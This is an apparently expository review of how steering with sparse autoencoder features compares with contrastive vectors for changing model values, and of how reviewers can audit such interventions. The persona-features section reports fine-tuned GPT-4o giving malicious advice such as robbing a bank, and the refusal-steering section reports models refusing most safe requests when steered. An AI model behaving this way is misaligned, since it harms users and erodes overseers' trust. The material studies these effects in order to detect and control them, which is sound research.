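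Some of these side effects may be predictable before steering. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured 300 features in each of four models. For each feature, Duan counted how many features in a later layer changed by more than a small threshold, then divided that count by the size of the change in the model's output scores. Dividing helps keep features from scoring well just because they do very little. Duan added each feature's direction instead of clamping the feature, so the intervention had the same sign on every text.

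Statistics that can be computed without steering, such as how close a feature's decoder direction is to those of other features, partly predicted the side effects. When Duan used them to pick features that should have few side effects, the chosen features did have fewer in GPT-2-small and Llama-3.1-8B, but the evidence was weaker in the other two models. The most useful statistic differed between models. Duan also added only one unit of each direction, so the predictions may not hold at strengths that visibly change a model's answers. An operator could use these statistics to shorten a list of candidate features, but would still have to run the value tests.

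### How many values does one feature change?

The best direct evidence that features change values precisely comes from *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested two small models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT, on 17 values, using yes-or-no questions such as "Should I continue until everything is perfect?" Single features changed an average of 4.3 values in Gemma and 4.2 in Llama. Role prompts, which gave the model a name, gender, job and personality type, changed 14.6 in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama.

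Neither the feature steering nor the role prompts were aimed at a particular value. The researchers took the 25 features that were most active on the words "your values" in the prompt and multiplied the activation of one at a time by 100, only at those words. A role prompt assigns the model a persona, such as an energy manager called Molly Lopez. If Molly's values differ from the model's usual ones in most respects, changing most of them is the intended effect.

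Kang and colleagues didn't match the size of the effects when they compared features with prompts. They counted any difference from the original score as a change, so a method could change fewer values just by being weaker. To show that features are more precise than prompts, they would have had to move a target value equally far with each and then count how many other values changed.

Another result from the same study comes closer to this. The researchers used an algorithm that infers cause and effect from statistical patterns to graph which values influence which others. Then, for each value, they took only the interventions that had changed it and measured how often other values changed too.

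| Share of other values that changed | Gemma, features | Gemma, role prompts | Llama, features | Llama, role prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from the graph | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Not expected | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

When an intervention changed one value, about half of the values that should have stayed the same also changed. Features did only slightly better than prompts, by 0.05 in Gemma and 0.01 in Llama. This comparison excludes interventions that didn't change the first value at all, but it still doesn't compare interventions at equal effect, because it counts a tiny change in that value the same as a large one.

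The counts and the rates are also hard to reconcile. If role prompts changed an average of 14.6 of Gemma's 17 values, the average rate of change should be about 86%, but both rates for Gemma's role prompts are well below that. The researchers measured the rates on a separate set of roles with fewer questions per value, which may explain some of the difference.

The graph itself could help predict normal spillover. When steering with features, the values it marked as likely to change changed 57% of the time in Gemma and 74% in Llama, compared with 43% and 49% for a graph that GPT-4o drew from Schwartz's theory. An operator may therefore estimate normal spillover better from the model's own answers than from research on people.

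The same feature could also strengthen a value when the model played one character and weaken it when it played another, so it makes sense to test an intervention with several prompts. Kang and colleagues didn't include a contrastive vector, so even a clear advantage for features over role prompts wouldn't show how features compare with contrastive vectors.

### Steering one value and testing the other nineteen

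*Steering Geometry*, from September 2026, includes both sparse autoencoder features and contrastive vectors. Abootorabi and colleagues steered the model toward each of 20 values in turn and tested it on the other 19, which gives 380 measurements for each method. Each question had one answer that expressed the tested value and one that was neutral. Each measurement is the change in how often the model chose the answer that expressed the value.

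The study is a good starting point for comparing side effects because the contrastive and feature-based vectors had fairly similar effects on their own targets. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the contrastive vectors raised the share of value-aligned answers by 11.7 percentage points and the feature-based vectors by 10.0. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 17.6 and 19.9 points, respectively.

The researchers sorted the 380 measurements by how far apart the two values are on Schwartz's circle, from one step for neighbours to ten for opposites. They then checked whether the average effect fell as the distance grew. A score of 1 means it fell at every step, and a negative score means it tended to rise. Four methods, including the contrastive and feature-based vectors, use the differences between activations on contrasting texts. They scored between 0.33 and 0.83 in Qwen and between 0.43 and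 0.99 in Llama. Three methods that trained a vector to produce the desired answers scored between 0.08 and 0.20 in Qwen and below zero in Llama, although they also shifted the values they targeted.

An operator who uses a contrastive vector can therefore expect its side effects to follow the theory to some extent, helping neighbouring values more than opposite ones. But the scores describe only the pattern of the side effects, not their size, because the researchers first subtracted each vector's average effect on the other values and made a similar correction for values that were easy to move.

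If a vector raises a neighbouring value by 6 points and the opposite value by 2, subtracting the average of 4 leaves +2 and −2. The vector then seems to have strengthened one value and weakened the other, although it raised both. A vector that raised all 19 other values equally would appear to have no side effects.

Such a general increase could easily happen in this experiment. For most of the questions, a person wrote the answer that expressed the value and a language model wrote the neutral one. Along with the value, the vectors may encode a preference for human writing or for answers that take a side. Subtracting the averages is reasonable for testing Schwartz's theory, because it removes differences unrelated to the circle. Comparing the specificity of the two methods would require the effects before this correction.

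The evidence linking a good fit to the circle with predictable side effects comes from seven methods in two models. A related score that accounts for the size of the effects had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the fit and 0.78 with how far the method moved its target. With only 14 cases, that difference is too small to show that the fit matters more.

### What a refusal feature did to arithmetic

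Steering with a feature can have side effects much larger than a shift in related values. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) wanted to make Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, refuse more harmful requests. They trained an autoencoder on its sixth layer and looked at the features that were active while the model refused one dangerous request. They then clamped each candidate and chose the feature that most consistently increased refusals.

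They compared it with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety, and with attention steering, which makes parts of the model attend more to that prompt. The table shows the percentage of requests the model refused and the percentage of benchmark questions it answered correctly.

| Phi-3 Mini | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
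| No steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| System prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Attention steering | 91.6 | 56.4 | 56.3 | 69.1 |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

Clamping the feature to 12 made the model refuse nearly all the harmful requests, but also about two-thirds of the safe ones. It nearly halved the MMLU score and more than halved the arithmetic score. The researchers found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so over-refusal doesn't explain the lower scores. On MMLU, the steered model picked option C far more often than the other options.

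Attention steering and clamping the feature to 10 both made the model refuse about 91% of harmful requests, but the clamp caused fewer refusals of safe requests and slightly smaller losses on the benchmarks. The system prompt had a weaker effect on single requests. Against attacks spread over several messages, it did about as well as clamping the feature to 12: the attacks succeeded 29% of the time with the prompt and 33% with the clamp. But the model scored 68.0 on MMLU with the prompt and only 36.0 with the clamp.

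O'Brien and colleagues also amplified a feature that made Phi-3 Mini talk about Western philosophy, which could lower benchmark scores even more than amplifying the refusal feature. At one point, the model falsely claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, clamping a refusal feature raised refusals of harmful requests from 59.8% to 80.0%, but lowered MMLU from 68.0% to 59.1% and GSM8K from 78.9% to 60.7%.

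The Phi-3 autoencoder had only 24,576 features, and a larger one might have contained a more precise feature for refusal. The researchers also didn't test a contrastive vector in these experiments. Their results show that steering with one well-chosen feature can do serious damage, but not that a vector would have done less.

### Are features more specific than vectors?

No published study appears to have shown that features steer values more specifically than contrastive vectors do. The studies by Anthropic and by Kang and colleagues did not include contrastive vectors, and the adjusted results in *Steering Geometry* can't settle the question. Some evidence from other kinds of tasks favours features.

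The strongest evidence comes from *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025), which selects features whose activation during generation correlates with correct answers. It measures side effects as the share of changed answers that went from right to wrong. On MMLU, Gemma-2-2B scored 52.2% without steering, 55.5% with one feature per layer and 55.1% with contrastive vectors. At this nearly equal accuracy, 21% of the answers changed by the features went from right to wrong, compared with 27% for the vectors.

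The gap was wider on the ambiguous questions in BBQ, which don't contain enough information to answer. A single feature and the contrastive vectors both reached an accuracy of 62.4%. None of the answers the feature changed went from right to wrong, compared with 20% of those the vectors changed. But the correct answer to every ambiguous question is that one can't tell, so a feature that merely made the model choose this answer more often could never turn a right answer into a wrong one on these questions, even if it did a lot of harm elsewhere.

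On BBQ's other questions, which do have a definite answer, Cho and colleagues report that the contrastive vectors turned 1,014 right answers wrong and only 612 wrong answers right, but also that accuracy rose from 75.4% to 76.3%. These two results can't describe the same runs. More importantly for values, the measure covers only the benchmark that the operator is trying to improve, so it wouldn't detect a change in the model's politics.

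Sparsity itself may reduce unintended changes. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* compares steering through a sparse autoencoder with steering through an otherwise identical one whose training didn't favour sparsity. The two reached their targets about equally well, but the second caused up to 4.9 times as much movement toward or away from other targets. That movement was in the model's internal representation, not its answers, and the comparison didn't include a contrastive vector.

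Other comparisons are less favourable to features. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found that either features or a contrastive vector could change refusal more efficiently, depending on how the researchers matched the two, including whether both acted at the same layer. In the moral foundations study by Yu and colleagues, the features lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's MMLU score more than the vector did at the same relative strength, though they usually moved the questionnaire scores further too.

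## What a reviewer can check in a feature and in a vector

Suppose a company has steered its model toward fairness, and someone outside the team has to approve the change. This reviewer needs to know what the intervention contains, where it is active, what it will do, and whether another team would have found the same thing. Compared with contrastive vectors, sparse autoencoder features make it much easier to see where an intervention is active and somewhat easier to see what it contains. They have little or no advantage for predicting what it will do or whether another team would have found it.

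### What is in the intervention

A reviewer can read the texts on which a feature is most active. If the intervention combines several features, the reviewer can also remove one, rebuild the direction and test it again.

But a set of texts that seems to make sense is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders and other methods can give plausible explanations even for randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing. One safeguard is to train another autoencoder on a randomly initialised copy of the model and have people label features from both autoencoders without knowing which is which. If the two sets of labels predict activations equally well, they provide little information about what the model has learned.

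A reviewer can read every text used to make a contrastive vector and check whether the two sets differ in length, tone or subject. No one could do this for an autoencoder's training data. However, reading the texts shows only which differences the vector might encode, not which ones it does.

Researchers often break a vector down into autoencoder features to see what it contains, but the resulting list can be long. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* did this for five traits, including autonomy and deference, with a dictionary of 16,384 features. Between 48 and 113 features made up half of each vector's squared length, but it took 315 to 595 to reach 95%. A reviewer could read the 48 labels for the autonomy vector in an afternoon, but they would cover only half of its squared length. These vectors also came from the autoencoder's decoder, so an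 ordinary contrastive vector may not break down as neatly.

### How an autoencoder can misread a vector

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed that the obvious way to list the features in a contrastive vector, running it through the encoder as if it were an activation, can be badly misleading. They built a corrigibility vector for Gemma-2-2B from 340 pairs of prompts and encoded it with a Gemma Scope autoencoder. When they encoded a vector of zeros, four of the five most active features were the same.

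| Feature | Activation, corrigibility vector | Activation, vector of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

This happens because the encoder adds a fixed offset to each feature's score. A difference between two averages is much shorter than an ordinary activation, so its effect on the scores is small compared with the offsets.

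Making the vector longer doesn't help. Suppose every ordinary activation scores about −90 on some feature before the encoder adds an offset of 90, so the feature usually ends up near zero. The average activations for both sets of texts include the −90, so subtracting one average from the other removes it. The encoder still adds 90, and nothing cancels it. Doubling the vector's length doubles whatever is left after the subtraction, but doesn't bring back the −90.

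The other fault is that an autoencoder can't represent a negative amount of a feature. A contrastive vector often contains negative amounts, because some features are more active on the negative texts than on the positive ones. This was true of 51.2% of the features that were active on either set of corrigibility prompts. The encoder sets such features to zero, and it may also activate an unrelated feature that points the opposite way.

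A small example shows how. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for favouritism with the direction (1, 0) and a feature for paperwork with the direction (−0.8, 0.6). The encoder scores an input by its dot product with each direction, adds no offsets and sets negative scores to zero. Every text in the fair set contains 1 unit of favouritism, every text in the unfair set contains 6, and none of them mentions paperwork. The activations are then (1, 0) and (6, 0), and the contrastive vector is (−5, 0). Encoding it gives

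favouritism: (−5)(1) + (0)(0) = −5, which becomes 0

paperwork: (−5)(−0.8) + (0)(0.6) = 4

A reviewer would conclude that the vector steers the model toward the topic of paperwork and is unrelated to favouritism. Decoding the result gives 4 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−3.2, 2.4), which points in a different direction from the original vector and might steer the model differently.

Mayne and colleagues found a case of this. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the negative corrigibility prompts but not on the positive ones. For the steering vector, the encoder gave this feature an activation of zero and instead activated feature 3517, which was rarely active on either set of prompts. The cosine similarity between the two features was −0.82.

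### Sounder ways to take a vector apart

The simplest remedy is to encode the texts first and then subtract. In the example, a fair text gives 1 unit of favouritism and an unfair text gives 6. Both have a negative score for paperwork, which the encoder sets to 0. Subtracting the unfair text from the fair one gives −5 units of favouritism and 0 of paperwork, which is correct. The encoder receives only ordinary activations, so its offsets work as intended, and subtracting after encoding allows negative amounts.

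Mayne and colleagues proposed this without testing it, but it gives the same mean feature difference that several of the hybrid steering methods use.

The autoencoder's reconstruction errors on both sets of texts still affect the result. The reviewer can measure how much of the vector v is missing from the list of features:

R = ‖v − Σ_j Δ_j d_j‖² / ‖v‖²

As before, Δ_j is feature j's mean difference and d_j is its decoder direction. If R is 0.4, the unexplained remainder has 40% of the vector's squared length and may contain part of the value itself.

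Another approach keeps the dictionary but replaces the encoder with a search for a few features that roughly add up to the vector. This avoids the problem with the offsets, but the search has to allow negative amounts of a feature. If the features for favouritism and paperwork point in nearly opposite directions, "less favouritism" and "more paperwork" may fit the vector almost equally well.

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) instead trained a new autoencoder, with only 16 units, on differences between activations. They matched each activation from the positive texts with the most similar one from the negative texts and subtracted one from the other. They labelled each unit by steering with it and having a language model describe how the answers changed, so each label describes the unit's effects rather than the texts that activate it.

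One contrastive vector, built by comparing medical questions and answers with general ones in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, combined cell-signalling terms, treatment jargon, and references to research studies and to disease. Steering with one of these parts usually introduced a more consistent concept from prompt to prompt than steering with the whole vector. Some of that improvement came from discarding the less clear parts.

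Their most useful result for a reviewer is that a vector built from unsafe and safe replies contained parts that made the model decline or call a request illegal, in both models and at both layers they tested. In three of these four cases, adding the whole vector did not raise the rate of unsafe behaviour. Removing one of those parts made the vector act more as its name suggests at the earlier layers, but had little effect at the later ones.

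The same could happen with values. Texts that describe unfair acts may lead a model to represent both unfairness and disapproval of it, and a vector built from them would then have effects that partly oppose each other. A reviewer might discover this by breaking the vector down into features, but not by reading the texts.

### Where it is active

The reviewer can ask for a log of the tokens on which a feature is active in a sample of real conversations. If the feature is active on 0.1% of tokens, a million tokens will produce 1,000 entries, few enough to check by hand.

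If the operator clamps the feature to zero, the log lists exactly the tokens that the edit changes. If the operator instead adds the decoder direction or clamps the feature to a high level, the log shows only where the feature would have been active without the edit.

The log can be hard to interpret when a feature represents a broad disposition. The personality features that Zhang and colleagues found were often active on conjunctions, commas and full stops. A reviewer who saw only these tokens would learn nothing about the disposition, so the log should include the surrounding passage.

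A reviewer can compute how far each activation extends along a contrastive vector, but this projection is almost never exactly zero, so the vector has no clear inactive state as a feature does. The reviewer therefore has to choose a threshold for counting the vector as active, such as the top 1% of projections on ordinary text. A high projection also doesn't prove that the value is present, since a direction may respond to tone as well, as Tam's partisan probe did.

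Projections are still useful for finding confounds. The reviewer can sort a large collection of new texts by projection and read those at both ends. If a fairness vector ranks legal documents at the top and chat messages at the bottom, it probably encodes formality.

### What it will do

A reviewer can't be sure what an intervention will do from a list of what it contains. The five trait vectors in the 35-billion-parameter model were nearly perpendicular, with no cosine similarity above 0.086, yet steering with them changed behaviour in overlapping ways. A reviewer who compared only the vectors would have expected five separate effects.

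Conversely, one direction can have several unrelated effects. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model toward a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer toward their own task but produce an unrelated third behaviour when added together.

Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, so we can't tell from them how common this behaviour is among ordinary contrastive vectors or features. But they do show that a reviewer can't safely assume that an untested strength will have an effect between those of two tested strengths, or that two approved vectors will be safe together. Approval should cover only the strengths and combinations that the operator has tested.

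The model's weights may help predict whether a feature will steer behaviour. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict this. The operator would still have to measure the effect.

Researchers could also test whether features are easier to audit than vectors. They could give one group of reviewers a feature's texts and activation log, another group a vector's training texts and projections, and a third group only the name of the value. All three groups would predict which way each of 50 test scores would move, with both interventions set to have the same effect on the target. If the third group predicted as well as the others, the extra material would not have helped reviewers predict effects. No published study appears to have run this test for a value.

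### Whether another team would find the same thing

Another team can easily rebuild either intervention from the right files. The training texts, model, layer and token position determine a contrastive vector exactly, and a dictionary file and a feature number determine a decoder direction. A team that started only from the word "fairness" would be much less certain to end up with the same direction.

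Braun and colleagues found that changing the prompt format can be enough to give a nearly perpendicular vector for the same behaviour. More encouragingly, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites earlier work in which independently trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction. But that work compared models trained to misbehave, so it doesn't show whether different sets of texts about a value would give similar vectors.

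Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in another so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They did this once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

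In Pythia 160M, a small research model, only 42% of the features were shared, with about 33,000 features per dictionary. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per dictionary, 30% were shared. In a comparison of nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the second dictionary was active on single characters inside longer words. So each dictionary probably lacks some meaningful features that another dictionary would contain.

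Two dictionaries overlapped more when the researchers trained them for longer, and less when the dictionaries were larger. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on the sum of the activation levels overlapped more than the newer TopK type, which limits the number of active features directly. The researchers trained most of these autoencoders on the output of a single feedforward layer. Overlap was lower on the residual stream in two of the three models compared.

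For an audit, the report has to give the exact dictionary and feature number, because "the fairness feature" doesn't adequately describe an intervention. Claims based on absence are also weaker, because if an auditor finds no feature for prejudice in an intervention, the dictionary may not have one.

A reviewer can check a named feature by training a second autoencoder from a different random seed, looking for a feature in it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original, and steering with that match at the same strength. Another autoencoder from Gemma Scope may not be an independent check, because Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that it had started all the Gemma Scope autoencoders from the same random seed.

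The feature's measured effects are real even if it has no match in another dictionary, because adding its decoder direction changes the model in the same way regardless. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations rather than as the list of features that the model truly uses.

### What persona features revealed

The best example of features explaining a change in a model's character is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), in which OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad answers, such as wrong advice about car maintenance. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank.

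To find out why, they ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 prompts and compared the average activation of each of 2.1 million features. They steered the original model with the 1,000 features that had increased most, and kept the ten that made it misbehave most without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent. Subtracting the same features from the fine-tuned models reduced their misbehaviour.

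The strongest of the ten was most active on speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards by giving it a persona. Several others were active on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. This suggested, as a list of numbers could not, that fine-tuning had strengthened characters the model had already learned, and that those characters behave badly in general, not only when discussing cars.

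The average difference between the two models' activations is a vector, and adding it to the original model's activations might have reproduced much of the misbehaviour. But it would have combined several things that the features separated. Steering with the "toxic persona" feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature could cause factual errors. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate sarcasm features, and training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate an understatement feature.

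The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. Its activation rose clearly when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the score on the misalignment test was still zero. The test first detected misbehaviour when somewhere between 25% and 75% of the data was bad.

Wang and colleagues call this a relatively straightforward audit, because they already knew about the misbehaviour and had prompts that produced it. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. But to show that these features caused the misbehaviour, they had to know what behaviour to test for. Their impression is that autoencoders helped them make progress faster than simpler methods, but they did not measure this.

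Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning has the same weakness as comparing badly matched texts. Training on car advice will activate more car features, whether the advice is good or bad. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) deals with this by comparing against a second model fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field. People then use the features' explanations to choose from the 200 that increased most, so the result still depends on human judgement.

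Such characters can also be found in advance without features. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* extracts a small set of persona directions from a model before any misaligned version of it exists. It then compares the set's effects with those of random sets of the same size.

### Whether reviewers need an autoencoder at all

Sparse autoencoders became popular partly because researchers thought a model's own neurons, the units inside its feedforward layers, were too hard to interpret. Like an autoencoder feature, a neuron has an activation level and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to that level. Unlike a feature, it is part of the model, so every team that studies the model will find the same neurons.

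In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misjudged neurons. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% more have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job, and Cammarata describes them as a rough guide.

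Other studies support parts of this argument. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in one Qwen model. A second model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active on a passage, and was right 95% of the time. This was a fairly easy test because the comparison passages were random text. The team also accepts that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features for tracing how a model computes its output.

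Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what neurons contribute to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" in two unrelated settings, text about the Gospel of John and text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Its automatic label, which describes when it activates, doesn't mention John. So a neuron's label, like a feature's, may not reveal its effect.

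*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Autoencoders are still worth keeping because, even if each neuron is readable, there may be too many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active on each token to stay within a small, fixed loss of accuracy in predicting text. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. By comparison, fewer than 300 features were active per token in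 Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, though those covered only one layer and reconstructed the activations less faithfully.

It is also unclear how far the argument applies to values. Cammarata's examples include neurons for Trump and the Titanic, which are much more specific than fairness or loyalty. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the companies knows whether the results hold for closed models, and that an auditor also needs to anticipate behaviour in untested situations.

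A reviewer can also check a contrastive vector using neurons. As with features, the reviewer subtracts each neuron's average activation over the negative texts from its average over the positive texts. These differences can be negative, and they don't depend on how a dictionary was trained. They leave out the attention layers' contribution, so they won't add up to the whole vector. But if the neurons and the features both point to formality, the reviewer has much stronger grounds for suspecting a confound than either list would give alone.

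### A record to ask for

Whichever tool the operator used, the reviewer should ask for a record with these entries.

| Entry | Feature | Contrastive vector |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Model version, layer, dictionary file, feature number | Model version, layer, token position, all texts |
| Contents | Texts with strong and weak activations; for a combination, each feature's weight | Differences in feature activations, including negative ones; the unexplained share R |
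| Activity | Share of tokens where it is active; a log with surrounding passages | Texts with the highest and lowest projections |
| Edit | Adding or clamping, strength, tokens edited | Adding or subtracting, strength, tokens edited |
| Effects | Value target, a choice task and off-target tests, at every approved strength | The same tests at the same effect on the target |
| Controls | Random directions of the same length | Random directions, and a vector from shuffled texts |
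| Repetition | Closest match in a second dictionary, and its effects | A vector from newly written texts, and its effects |

The operator should supply the texts, dictionary and final direction as files. The reviewer can then rebuild the direction and compare it with the one in the running model. If their cosine similarity is clearly below 1, the files describe a different intervention from the one in use.
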